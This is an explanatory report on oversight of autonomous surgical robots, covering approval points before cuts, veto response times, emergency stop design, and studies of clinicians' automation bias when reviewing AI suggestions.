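In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over the robot's left arm in an awkward position. A safety program that monitors the joint limits stopped the robot before the policy could move anything, and the team finished the operation by hand. The policy succeeded every time it got to act, but a hospital would still count the fourth case as a failure of the robot. All four rabbits survived the week of observation with no visible abnormality.

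The starting check let the policy take over even when measurements were outside the demonstrated range, so it was not a strict approval point. In two of the three successful operations, two of the six measurements were out of range at the handover. The policy still succeeded, but a check like this depends entirely on the surgeon's judgement of when a deviation matters.

The policy put little strain on the incisions. Its instrument shafts stayed within 0.84 mm of the points where they entered the body, well below the 5 mm deviation at which the robot would have stopped. Every reading above 5 mm that day came while a person was teleoperating the arms.

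### Why the surgeon had to press the key

The surgeon set the phase because the software could not. The policy uses only 0.2 seconds of observations, too little to distinguish when to lift the appendix from when to cut it. Yee and colleagues had built a separate program to recognise the phase from the video, but in the live rabbits its output matched the surgeon's choice on only 24.6% of control steps, about the same as picking one of the four phases at random (25%).

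An earlier test on a rabbit cadaver showed how the program could go wrong. It reached the final phase, the cut, after a median of 10.6 seconds, and by design it could not return to an earlier phase. In simulation, 81% of runs got as far as closing the jaws on the tissue without a safety violation when the program was given the correct phase, compared with 25% when it used its own guess.

The keypress was therefore a technical necessity, but it worked partly like step-level confirmation, because the surgeon decided when the lifting ended and the cutting began. It was not a real approval point, because the robot didn't propose the next phase and wait for an answer, so the surgeon had to keep up with it as it moved. In the third rabbit, all four phases took 14.7 seconds, an average of less than four seconds each. That is enough time to follow the robot's progress but hardly enough to examine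 the anatomy, which the surgeon would have had to do before handing over control.

Phase-recognition software will probably improve until the robot no longer needs the key. Designers will then have to decide whether to keep it. If they see it only as a workaround for weak software, they could remove the surgeon's last decision before the cut without discussing whether it made the operation safer.

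### Correcting a mistake or asking first

A robot can correct its own mistake only if it notices the mistake in time and can still undo it. When SRT-H misses a grasp, it can do both, because the empty gripper is visible on camera and another attempt takes a few seconds. The same is true when the clip applier is mistakenly placed around both tubes, as long as the clip has not closed. After a mistaken cut, an instruction such as "move the gripper to the left" cannot undo the damage.

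The robot would probably not detect a wrong cut either. It learned when to correct itself from images of badly placed instruments, but a neat cut through the wrong duct looks like a success, as it did to most of the surgeons in Way and colleagues' series.

If the robot asks first, the surgeon can prevent a wrong cut, but only by noticing what the robot has missed. Questions also take time and attention. If SRT-H had asked about every correction, it would have interrupted the surgeon about six times per gallbladder over problems it solved by itself. Asking before each cut would take only two questions, or eight if the surgeon also approved every clip. It seems sensible to let the robot correct itself while positioning an instrument and have it ask before the instrument closes.

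*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* describes another option, in which the system blends the surgeon's commands with the robot's and gives the robot more control when the robot is more certain. This could work well for steering an instrument, but it is less useful for a cut, because closing the blades on the duct is an all-or-nothing action.

Most other recent work with learned robots in live animals involves actions that a surgeon can undo. The robot in *An Expertise Transfer Framework For Autonomous Surgical Assistance* (2026) provided the surgeon's view throughout complete soft-tissue operations. The view was better than with a human assistant, and people reported a lower workload. Yee and colleagues also cite an earlier team that used policies to hold back tissue, pick up gauze and place clips in a live animal, without electric current. In *In vivo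 feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery*, Liang, Thareja and colleagues (2026) used humanoid robots to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs, but the robots were teleoperated and made no decisions.

The robot in *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) assists the surgeon by holding the bowel taut. The surgeon points at a piece of bowel with an instrument, and the robot grasps it, then holds still until the surgeon has taken hold of the other end before pulling. The surgeon has to take hold of that end anyway, so doing it serves as consent and the surgeon never has to answer a question on a screen.

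This robot succeeded in 12 of 15 trials on pig bowel outside the body. In two of the three failures, it grabbed two pieces of bowel at once and continued to the end of the task. The surgeon can have it let go, but a robot that doesn't detect that it is holding two pieces should not be cutting them. Mazza and colleagues have also tried it in live pigs, but have so far published only examples, including failed grasps that they attribute to the lack of depth vision.

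### Looking again sooner

A learned policy usually predicts a short run of movements and carries it out without checking the camera again. If the tissue slips during the run, the robot continues with movements planned for the tissue's old position. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that shortens the run when the policy appears unsure.

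Their policy starts from random numbers and turns them into a run of movements. The method has it do this twice, with slightly different random numbers but the same images, and then measures how far apart the two results are at each step *i*:

δᵢ = ‖Aᵢ⁽¹⁾ − Aᵢ⁽²⁾‖

Here A⁽¹⁾ and A⁽²⁾ are the two predicted runs. If the policy's prediction is confident, a small change at the start makes little difference and δ stays small. The robot carries out the first run up to the step where δ exceeds a fixed limit or jumps from one step to the next. It then takes new images and predicts again. Each executed part of a run has a minimum length, so that the robot doesn't stop too often, and a maximum of 25 steps.

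Su and colleagues tested the method on artificial tissue, with 20 trials for each task. The robot succeeded in 80% of trials at grasping, lifting and cutting out a piece of tissue, compared with 55% for the same policy with runs of fixed length. Success at picking up a needle and passing it from one arm to the other rose only from 55% to 60%, a difference of one trial. In one recorded trial, the runs averaged about 24 steps while the robot lifted the tissue and 17 while it cut, so the method intervened most where the tissue was changing shape.

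A simpler change, choosing a better fixed run length, may explain much of the improvement. In a second, smaller test on the cutting task, the robot succeeded in 40% of trials with runs of the maximum length, 60% with the best fixed length, and 70% with the adaptive method. With ten trials each, the difference between the best fixed length and the adaptive method is again one trial.

Predicting more often is not always safer, either. When Yee and colleagues had their simulated robot predict again after every movement instead of every three, the share of runs in which an instrument strayed dangerously far from its entry point rose from 19% to 69%. Su and colleagues warn that very short sequences of movements can make the motion uneven where one sequence joins the next, which may be part of the reason.

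The adaptive method makes the robot observe the scene again but never involves a person. A designer could use the same signal to call the surgeon when the two predictions keep diverging, but that would catch only mistakes made when the policy is uncertain. If the policy misidentifies the common bile duct as the cystic duct with high confidence, both predictions will lead to the same wrong place and δ will stay small. An approval point before every cut involves the surgeon regardless of δ.

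### How far should autonomy go?

In Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*, Krieger calls SRT-H a proof of concept and says it shows that robots can perform complex procedures autonomously. Next, his group wants to train the system on more kinds of surgery and have it carry out a complete operation. In New Atlas' *World's first robot surgery*, he compares SRT-H to a robot that has learned to navigate any road in any condition. He told Courthouse News that the aim is not to replace surgeons.

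Pierre Dupont, who develops robots for heart surgery at Boston Children's Hospital, also expects more autonomy but wants it to come gradually. In Harvard Gazette's *Dr. Robot will see you now?*, he says that a robot must detect when it can't handle a case, for example because the patient has unusual anatomy, and that the technology for this still needs work. SRT-H's training did not include such cases, because the team removed the unusual specimens.

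Surgeons, engineers and officials at a December 2025 workshop in Indianapolis were more cautious about soft tissue. They expected autonomy to arrive one task at a time, with camera control, bone cutting and suturing along a set path in the near term, and soft-tissue dissection and the control of bleeding much later (Wachs, 2026, *Workshop on Robotics & AI in Medicine*). For now, they thought it most realistic for robots to carry out set tasks while surgeons supervise and step in. They expected people to lead complex operations for the foreseeable future.

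The rabbit study came nine months later and fits this forecast better than it may seem to, because although a robot cut soft tissue in a living animal, a surgeon had positioned the instruments and chose when each phase began. SRT-H likewise started after people had finished the dissection. Krieger's view has more support on instrument handling, where learned policies have improved quickly. Neither experiment tested whether a robot can decide which tissue to cut, so the workshop's caution about that still applies.

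Dupont thinks a good surgical robot should act like a highly experienced colleague, explaining what it is about to do and asking whether the clinician agrees. He thinks such robots would help most in smaller hospitals, where a clinician may do a particular procedure only ten times a year. This is an attractive way to spread expertise, but the robot would often be asking someone less expert in the procedure than it is. The clinician could still give the robot information it may not have, such as the patient's history or wishes. It is much less certain that they would notice if the robot had identified the wrong duct.

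## How is an approval point before a cut built?

SRT-H makes small mistakes and corrects them. Krieger's group chose a different design for a robot that cuts tumours out of kidneys, because a mistake there may stay hidden until the operation is over. Ethan Kilmer, Pit Henrich and colleagues describe this robot in *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy*. The robot shows a supervisor the plan for each cut, and the cutting arm stays still until the supervisor approves.

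### Cutting out a kidney tumour

In a partial nephrectomy, the surgeon removes a tumour together with a layer of healthy tissue around it, called the margin, and leaves the rest of the kidney. Too thin a margin may leave cancer behind, and too thick a margin reduces the patient's kidney function. A pathologist checks the outer surface of the removed piece under a microscope and finds cancer cells there in about 5.5% of operations, which means the cut went too close to the tumour. The result arrives hours or days after the operation, when cancer cells may already have spread.

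The hardest part is cutting underneath the tumour. The surgeon has to pull the tumour up to get there, which hides it behind the margin tissue and stretches the tissue out of the shape it had on the scan.

The robot has two arms. One carries a depth camera and a needle that cuts with electric current, and the other lifts the tumour with a vacuum gripper. The camera captures only the surface, so a neural network infers where the tumour and the margin lie beneath it. The team trains a separate network for each patient on simulated operations. The robot first cuts a ring around the tumour, then cuts underneath it in slices 3 mm apart. Before each cut, it takes a new image, infers the anatomy again and proposes a path. If the supervisor rejects it, the robot takes another image and plans again.

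The team used scans of four patients to mould four model kidneys from a gel that conducts electricity, and set the robot a margin of 6 mm. The robot operated twice on each model. In a second set of trials, it took only one image, at the start, and then assumed that the tumour and margin kept their shape and moved with the gripper. A kidney surgeon also removed one tumour from each model by hand.

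| | Robot, new image before each cut | Robot, one image | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours attempted | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Removed with a clean margin | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Average margin (mm) | 6.41 | 3.78 | 4.25 |
| Closest cut to the tumour, on average (mm) | 2.17 | – | 0.57 |
| Kidney tissue removed (cm³) | 11.6 | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| Average time | 12 min 2 s | 6 min 31 s | 3 min 46 s |

The robot made 77 cuts, each with a new image, without entering a tumour. It also removed more than twice as much kidney as the surgeon, who was free to choose a thinner margin. The test covered only eight operations on four shapes of gel, which did not bleed.

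### Four layers of protection

The robot has four safety layers:

1. **Hardware cut-offs.** An assistant can disable the link through which the computer commands the arms, which then hold still. The assistant can also unplug the needle, which ends the current at once.
2. **A real-time halt.** The supervisor can shut down the program that controls the motion. The cutting arm's own controller notices within 0.002 seconds and begins a controlled stop, whatever stage the plan has reached.
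3. **Speed limits.** The arms move at no more than 2 mm/s while cutting or inside tissue, 5 mm/s close to it and 60 mm/s in free space.
4. **Plan approval.** The supervisor must approve each displayed plan before the cutting arm moves.

The first three layers limit the damage once something starts to go wrong. The team regards the fourth layer as the main protection against an unintended cut, and the team's log supports this. Over the eight operations, the supervisor asked for a new plan 20 times, and nobody used the emergency halt or unplugged the needle. The study's only emergency halt came in a single-image trial, when the needle got too close to the gripper.

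If each of those requests rejected one plan, the supervisor rejected 20 of 97 plans, or about one in five. The STAR researchers reported no such figure. The supervisor rejected plans when the anatomy on the screen clearly differed from the kidney on the table, because the software had mistaken part of the background for kidney. Such errors can be large. In a separate test, when the team switched off a filter that trims the edges of the kidney's image, the inferred centre of the tumour was on average 13 mm from its true position, compared with 2 mm with the filter on. Approval therefore probably prevented some bad cuts, but the number is unknown because the team never ran a rejected plan.

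Each rejection seems to add about a minute. The same tumour took 9 minutes 53 seconds with one new plan and 17 minutes 37 seconds with eight, but the gripper also lost its hold three times on the model with eight, which may explain part of the difference.

### Three seconds to object

Suppose that the supervisor approves a good plan and the needle then strays towards the tumour. The response window is the width of the margin divided by the speed of the needle:

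*T* = *d* ÷ *v* = 6 mm ÷ 2 mm/s = 3 s

The supervisor's reaction and the arm's braking both use up part of this time. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, divide the reaction into noticing the movement, deciding to act and moving a hand to the stop button. They cite an experiment in which people pressed a button to raise a robot arm, but the arm came towards them instead. They hit the stop button after 0.53 seconds on average, and a response two standard deviations slower took 1.42 seconds. The hand movement is a small part of this. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, measured average movement times of 0.11 to 0.17 seconds, depending on the size and position of the button. The kidney robot's supervisor has to end a computer program instead, which probably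 takes longer.

A distracted person also needs longer. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews how quickly drivers take back control when an automated car asks them to. In an earlier analysis of 520 cases, drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds after the request to begin deliberately steering or braking. The average was 1.14 seconds in data from four manufacturers' real cars, but some drivers take far longer than average.

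The arm's braking time is short. Ge, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ARTS*, tested a stop button on a research robot with arms from the same manufacturer. A tool moving at 10 mm/s stopped within 0.72 mm, the distance it covers in 0.07 seconds at that speed. The stopping distance grew almost in proportion to the speed, so 0.07 seconds is also a fair estimate at 2 mm/s.

The table shows how much of the response window remains after the supervisor has reacted and the arm has stopped. A negative number means the needle has already reached the tumour.

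| Supervisor's response | Left at 2 mm/s (3 s window) | Left at 10 mm/s (0.6 s window) |
|---|---|---|
| Average reaction to a wrong robot movement (0.53 s) | 2.40 s | 0.00 s |
| Slow reaction to the same (1.42 s) | 1.51 s | −0.89 s |
| Average driver taking back control (2.72 s) | 0.21 s | −2.19 s |

At 2 mm/s, even someone who responds like the average driver barely stops the needle in time. At 10 mm/s, a supervisor with average reactions stops it at the edge of the tumour, and anyone slower cuts into it. Someone who responds like the average driver would need a margin of 28 mm at that speed.

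Slow movements are harder to notice, which offsets some of the benefit of a lower speed. Helander and colleagues had nine men stop a robot arm when it went past its target. The men reacted after about 0.25 seconds when the arm moved at 45 cm/s, and 0.40 seconds at 15 cm/s. The slower arm still travelled less before it stopped, 6 cm compared with 10.9 cm. But both speeds are far above 2 mm/s, and a supervisor may take even longer to notice a needle drifting slowly off course.

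Three seconds is also optimistic because it assumes the full margin. The robot's closest cut came within 2.2 mm of the tumour on average, which leaves about 1.1 seconds. Most importantly, this time starts when the needle turns towards the tumour, even if nobody can see the turn. Underneath the tumour, the needle disappears into similar-looking tissue whether or not it is on the right path. Even visible trouble can take a long time to recognise. In the simulations of *Surgical simulation in emergency management and communication improves performance*, medical students took 45 seconds on average to recognise surgical bleeding before training and 28 seconds after.

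### When is a veto enough?

A veto is enough when the supervisor can see the mistake as it happens, even a slow response comes in time, and stopping leaves the patient no worse off. Moving an empty arm through open space usually meets these conditions. So does a gripper losing its hold on the tumour. When this happened, the team reattached the gripper by hand.

A cut beneath the tumour fails the first condition. The supervisor lacks information, not time, so slowing the needle further would not help. With prior approval, the supervisor can judge the whole path on a recent image while the arm is still, and compare it with the other evidence. The veto remains useful after approval, because the tissue can slip or the needle can leave the approved path. The kidney robot therefore needs approval to catch a bad plan, as well as a low speed and a halt in case something goes wrong while it carries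 out a good one.

Relying on a veto alone is also demanding for the supervisor. *Early Failure Detection in Autonomous Surgical Soft-Tissue Manipulation via Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) points out that a person who has to decide when to intervene must watch continuously and predict what the robot will do next. The paper proposes instead that the robot hand over control when its uncertainty is high.

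Experience with robots may not make people veto sooner. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people watch a simulated robot explore tunnels and step in once, when it seemed to be in difficulty. Novices stepped in earliest. People who knew robots better waited longer to give the robot a chance to recover on its own. Waiting is sensible in a tunnel, but with the kidney robot each second can use up a third of the margin. Only five of the participants were experienced, so the finding is tentative.

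Some designers put an approval point between all steps, however risky each one is. *Unleashing the Potential*, a 2025 report on the first use in patients of an automatic robot for repairing the aorta, describes a robot that moves devices through the blood vessels in a series of programmed steps. After each step, the surgeon clicks a button to start the next. The robot could run the whole series without stopping, but the team added the confirmations to meet ethical and safety requirements.

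This approval is simpler than the kidney robot's. Surgeons set the distances, speeds and angles from the preoperative plan, so the click mainly confirms that the last step went well. It suits procedures in which each device must be in place before the next one follows.

### What should the supervisor see?

The kidney robot displays its planned path with the anatomy that the network has inferred. The software calculates the path from that anatomy, so the two always agree. If the network puts the tumour 13 mm too far to the left, the display will still show a 6 mm margin, but around the wrong place. The supervisor can detect this error only by comparing the display with the real kidney. It would be better to draw the path on the live camera image too, where the supervisor could more easily see it crossing the wrong tissue.

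A camera image does not show the boundary beneath the tumour either, so the supervisor needs evidence from another source. Kilmer's team proposes adding ultrasound or fluorescence imaging and using any disagreement between it and the network as a check for the surgeon. This will be difficult because ultrasound cannot cross the air gaps that cutting opens up, and fluorescence penetrates only a few millimetres of tissue.

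The supervisor should also see what has changed since the last approval. The supervisor judged 97 plans over eight operations, about 12 per tumour, and a small shift is easy to miss when each plan looks much like the one before. The display could keep the previous path and tumour outline visible in a fainter colour, and show the distance between the old and new positions in millimetres.

The third thing to show the supervisor is how uncertain the robot's estimate is. The team tested how much the network's estimate of the tumour's centre varied when something blocked the camera's view. The standard deviation was 0.49 mm with a clear view, 0.78 mm with fake blood on the kidney and 1.85 mm with instruments in the way. A supervisor can compare a figure in millimetres directly with the 6 mm margin, which is harder with a confidence score such as 87%. The estimates can agree and still be wrong,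 as can the two predictions in Su and colleagues' method.

### When should an approval lapse?

All four single-image trials failed, which shows the danger of acting on an outdated plan. In three, the needle punctured the tumour, and in the fourth, the supervisor halted the robot. The gripper's suction deforms the tumour as soon as it comes on, before the arm has moved, and pulling then stretches the margin. The robot's estimate of the remaining margin was therefore too large.

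In a separate test, the team estimated the tumour's position by assuming it moved rigidly with the gripper. The estimated centre was off by 6.3 mm on average, more than the whole margin.

The kidney robot therefore needs a new approval for every cut. STAR requested one when a marker had moved more than 3 mm. Approving each cut is simpler and needs no markers, but the robot must request approval even if nothing has changed, and a shift during a cut does not end the approval. A designer could combine the two, so that approval lapses at the end of the cut, or earlier if the tissue moves too far.

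The margin sets an upper limit for "too far". If the robot typically locates the tumour to within 2 mm, 4 mm of the 6 mm margin remains for movement. A careful designer would allow less, because some errors are larger than average.

Approval should also lapse when the robot loses its clear view or its predictions become much less certain, even if nothing has measurably moved. Kilmer's team suggests using the network's uncertainty to trigger a new plan automatically. Su and colleagues' method, which cuts a run of movements short when two predictions diverge, could serve the same purpose. The robot should not treat the new plan as already approved, because if it replans and continues by itself, it is no longer following the path the supervisor approved.

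### When waiting does harm

A patient's condition can worsen while a surgical robot waits for an answer, though designers tend to assume that waiting does no harm.

In partial nephrectomy, for example, surgeons clamp the kidney's blood vessels before they cut out the tumour, which leaves the kidney without blood until they release the clamp. The gel models had no blood supply to interrupt. In a patient, the robot would leave the kidney without blood for eight minutes longer than the surgeon would. If the supervisor spent ten seconds on each of 12 plans, approval would take up two of those minutes. The surgeon could save a little time by approving the first cut before applying the clamp. The team could probably save more by improving the robot, which swings its arm back and forth between imaging and cutting. Capturing and interpreting an image takes only about a third of a second.

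Bleeding allows even less time. Surgeons interviewed for *Elicitation of trustworthiness requirements for highly dexterous teleoperation systems with signal latency* said they must respond to it within seconds. Krieger's group is also working on a robot for this, described in *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding Control* (Fan, Eagleson and colleagues, 2026). They pumped artificial blood through pig spleens outside the body and cut them with a scalpel. One robot arm sucked the blood away while the other sealed the wound with electric current. Across seven injuries, the robot treated an average of 82.9% of the bleeding surface, though treating a surface does not always stop the bleeding.

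If such a robot paused before doing anything, blood would collect over the wound and hide what the supervisor had to judge. Fan and colleagues list four ways of controlling bleeding: suction, packing the wound with absorbent material, sealing with electric current, and tying off the vessel. The first two are easy to reverse and also clear the view. A robot could therefore start suction immediately, subject to a veto, and ask for approval to seal or tie while the suction continues. The surgeon could agree to this before the operation, when there is time to think about it.

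A pause in the middle of a cut can be worse than finishing the cut or never starting it. A half-cut artery may bleed more than a fully cut one, because it is held open, whereas a fully cut artery can pull back and narrow. A half-detached tumour leaves a raw surface beneath it, and the tissue can shift during the pause. Approval points therefore belong between cuts, where the kidney robot has them. An emergency halt has to work at any moment, so the designer must also decide what should happen if someone uses it halfway through a cut.

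### Stopping without letting go

Safety standards for machinery distinguish three categories of stop. In Category 0, the machine loses power immediately. In Category 1, it comes to a controlled stop and then loses power. In Category 2, it comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on.

Ge and colleagues chose a Category 2 stop for the supervisor's button on ARTS, their three-armed research robot. The button works independently of the software and stops all three arms together. The motors stay on and hold the instruments in place, so the arms do not sag. In tests, the stopped tool drifted by at most 0.014 mm. Each arm also has an emergency stop that cuts its power, which is the better choice if the motors are faulty.

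Stopping the arms does not necessarily stop the electrosurgical current. On ARTS, a person has to switch off the electrosurgical unit separately. On the kidney robot, the supervisor halts the arms and an assistant pulls the plug. If the assistant is slow, the needle keeps burning in one place. Designers should make any halt also cut the current. This looks feasible, since ARTS already has hardware that lets software switch the current on and off. The rabbit robot had a partial version of this safeguard, in which current could flow only while five conditions held.

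A holding state has to specify what each instrument does. For the kidney robot, the current should be off and the needle still, but the gripper should keep its suction on, because releasing it would let a half-detached tumour fall back onto the wound. If the robot is pressing on a bleeding vessel, it should keep pressing. Even a motionless needle may not be safe for long, because the patient's breathing can push tissue against it. Once the current is off, the robot may need to withdraw the needle along the path it entered by.

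Sometimes the team has to move the robot out of the way. In keyhole surgery, the arms are attached to ports in the patient's body, and staff must detach them before they can open the abdomen or start chest compressions. *When seconds matter* (Büdeyri, Ramspott and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that reduced the time for this from 3 minutes to 40 seconds through repeated drills. The robot's design also affects the time. In the simulations of *Resuscitation during robotic-assisted pelvic surgery*, staff took 20.8 seconds on average to detach a da Vinci and 41.0 seconds to detach another robot. An arm that holds its position firmly is useful during a short pause, but staff also need a quick way to release it by hand in case of cardiac arrest.

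After someone presses the stop button on ARTS, the arms cannot move again until someone resets them separately, so releasing the button does not restart them. For a cutting robot, the reset should not restore the old approval, because the tissue may have moved or bled during the stop. The robot should take a new image, show a new plan and wait for the supervisor to approve it.

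## Do people catch a robot's mistakes when asked to approve its steps?

The kidney robot's supervisor rejected about one plan in five, so people do sometimes refuse a robot's plan. But nobody deliberately inserted a bad plan to see whether the supervisor would notice. Researchers have hardly begun to test this with surgeons. Most of the evidence comes from doctors who read scans with AI, and from the checklists and alerts that hospitals have used for years. It suggests that people catch some of a machine's errors and miss many, especially when they have no separate way to check.

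### Three ways to approve a bad stitch

Suppose a robot like STAR proposes a line of 20 stitches, and the twelfth would catch only one of the two layers of bowel. The surgeon might still approve the plan because they trust the robot too much (automation bias), their attention has faded, or they don't have a clear picture of what is happening.

Automation bias leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems that the system has not flagged, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* calls these errors of commission and omission. A surgeon makes an error of commission by accepting a flawed plan because the line looks neat and the spacing is even. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training* warns that precise numbers can look more certain than the data behind them, and a precisely drawn plan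 may have the same effect. A surgeon can make an error of omission with STAR, whose software warns of likely collisions between tool and tissue. If no warning appears, the surgeon may assume that the twelfth stitch is sound, although the robot has no sensor to check for both layers.

People's vigilance fades over time, and they also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people searched artificial baggage scans for targets. They missed 7% of the targets when half of the scans contained one, and 30% when one scan in a hundred did. People are therefore more likely to miss a robot's error if the robot rarely makes one.

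Situation awareness means perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. To stop the twelfth stitch, the surgeon has to see the edge of the bowel, realise that the lower layer has slipped back, and foresee that the needle will miss it. A surgeon who has sewn the first eleven stitches by hand already knows how the tissue is behaving, but one who looks up only when prompted for approval has to work it out again each time. The console can make this harder. *Workflow disruptions in robot-assisted surgery* notes that surgeons tend to become immersed in it and lose track of the patient, the robot's arms and the team.

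### Experiments with surgeons and robots

*Human-Robot collaboration in surgery* (Colan, Davila and colleagues, 2025) reviews 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon autonomously, usually by moving the camera. The results it summarises cover workload, time, comfort and ease of use, but not the share of robot errors that the surgeon noticed.

Many of these robots reduced the surgeon's workload. For example, the robot in *A neurotechnological aid for semi-autonomous suction in robotic-assisted surgery* sucked away blood by itself, and people finished the task faster and found it less demanding. A surgeon with less to do may have more attention left for checking the robot, or may stop paying attention to it, and we can't tell which from workload scores alone.

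*Communication Modalities for Supervised Teleoperation in Highly Dexterous Tasks* (2017) compared different amounts of supervision in two surgical tasks. The robot made a simple horizontal incision best with very little supervision. On a harder task, more human involvement improved the results but made the work slower. This supports asking for approval where the robot's perception is weak, though it doesn't show how many errors people caught.

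An experiment in Leipzig tested how automatic protection affects what surgeons notice. A hand-held drill stopped by itself near structures marked in advance on a CT scan. Fourteen medical students and recent graduates hollowed out the bone behind the ear of an artificial skull, once with this protection and once without. Three injured a large vein without it, and nobody did with it. Partway through, the experimenters interrupted them to ask about the anatomy they had just exposed. On average, they answered 1.64 of three questions correctly without the protection and 1.0 with it.

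The drill prevented injuries, but its users seem to have been less aware of the anatomy, which they would need to know to catch a mistake in the marked scan. The evidence for this is weak, because three other measures of situation awareness showed no significant difference. The protection also raised the average time from 64 to 100 minutes, mainly because the drill often stopped for technical reasons, such as the tracking camera losing sight of it. The participants found these stops frustrating and had to look up from the microscope each time to find out why.

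In *Quantitative Analysis of Situation Awareness During Autonomous Vehicle Handover*, Levendovics, Drexler and colleagues (2025) ran a driving experiment on a da Vinci console. Fifteen people typed a text message while a simulated car drove itself, until an alarm sounded three seconds before the car reached a pedestrian. Over four rounds, participants did not get significantly faster at taking over, but they understood the situation better and had fewer collisions. Takeover time did not correlate with collisions. If the same is true in surgery, how fast a surgeon answers an approval request is a poor measure of how good the answer is.

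To catch a mistake, people also need to see some sign of it. In the tunnel experiment by Jiang and colleagues, novices stepped in when they saw clear signs of trouble, such as the robot stopping or making no progress. A plan for a bad stitch shows no such sign, and the robot will carry it out smoothly.

### When the suggestion is wrong

SAGES's *Risk and liability in the deployment of AI systems for surgery* warns that surgeons may passively accept a wrong recommendation from AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes some direct evidence of this, from a test by Leon and colleagues. Surgeons rated five language models' answers to 15 complex heart surgery cases, then saw expert answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.57% of their ratings from yes to no and 2.59% from no to yes. The difference suggests a leaning towards approval,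 though it may partly reflect the surgeons having more yes ratings to change, if most of their first ratings were yes.

Experiments with scans are less like surgery but measure the effect of wrong advice better. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in 20 brain scans, with and without an AI that sometimes marked harmless vessels.

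| Readers | Mammograms rated correctly: with a right suggestion → with a wrong one | Brain scans rated unremarkable: without AI → with a false AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% → 19.8% | 63.3% → 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% → 24.8% | 60.0% → 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% → 45.5% | 63.3% → 63.3% |

Experience helped in both experiments, but it fully protected people only in the one with brain scans. The mammogram figures somewhat exaggerate the harm of wrong suggestions because they compare them with right suggestions instead of no suggestion, so part of the gap is the benefit of good advice. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* compared the same people's answers before and after the AI's feedback. Wrong feedback lowered accuracy by only 4.8 percentage points overall and 9.6 among students, while correct feedback raised it by 13.4.

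AI can also mislead people when it finds nothing. Sánchez reports that, among cancers the AI missed, ten British breast-screening readers detected a median of 71% without the AI but only 39% with it. The test was small and included unusually many AI errors. The result still matters for robots that ask only when they are unsure, because surgeons may feel reassured when the robot doesn't ask.

Training in how AI fails does not remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% did. Half of the doctors received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. These doctors averaged 73.3% for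 their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The gap was probably larger on the three altered cases, because the averages also include the three cases with sound advice. The training may have helped somewhat, since no untrained doctors took part for comparison.

### Two people with the same wrong idea

A person who agrees with a wrong suggestion may have been wrong without it too. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) covers 5,264 readings in which pathologists used AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of them, and the pathologists' final diagnosis matched its error in 93. Counting all 93 as automation bias would overstate the effect, because in 81 of them the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. In the other 12, the pathologist had changed from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one.

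The AI misled pathologists in only 12 of the 120 readings, but at most 39 of the 120 can have been correct before its help, so it misled them in at least 31% of those. Overall, the AI did far more good than harm. It corrected 477 wrong diagnoses, while 32 readings became less accurate after the AI's help.

For surgical robots, the 81 shared errors are the more worrying result. People and software tend to fail on the same difficult cases because both work from the same misleading image. If a robot misread the bile ducts as the surgeons in Way and colleagues' series did, the surgeon supervising it might misread them too and approve the wrong cut. New evidence about the anatomy can prevent this, but warning surgeons about automation bias can't, because the surgeon isn't deferring to the robot.

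Other results are less discouraging. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a pathology experiment, reported automation bias in only about 7% of cases. The bias was not more frequent under time pressure, but the experiment may have had too few cases of it to detect a change. Time pressure does seem to have made the resulting errors worse.

People may even be more sceptical of a machine than of a colleague. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a second reader checked a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. But the AI raised more false alarms, and final accuracy was lower when it read first, at 80.8% against 85.0% with a human first reader. The source of the advice evidently doesn't matter in every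 setting. Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice did similar harm whether doctors thought it came from an AI or from a human expert.

### Losing the skill to check

A surgeon must know what a good suture plan looks like to judge one, and that knowledge may fade without practice. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel that may become cancerous. Sánchez reports that Budzyń and colleagues examined 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI by 19 experienced doctors in Poland. The doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of patients in the three months before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

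The drop is large enough to take seriously, but it may have other causes. The patients may have differed between the two periods, and the study had no comparison group of clinics without AI. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss lasts.

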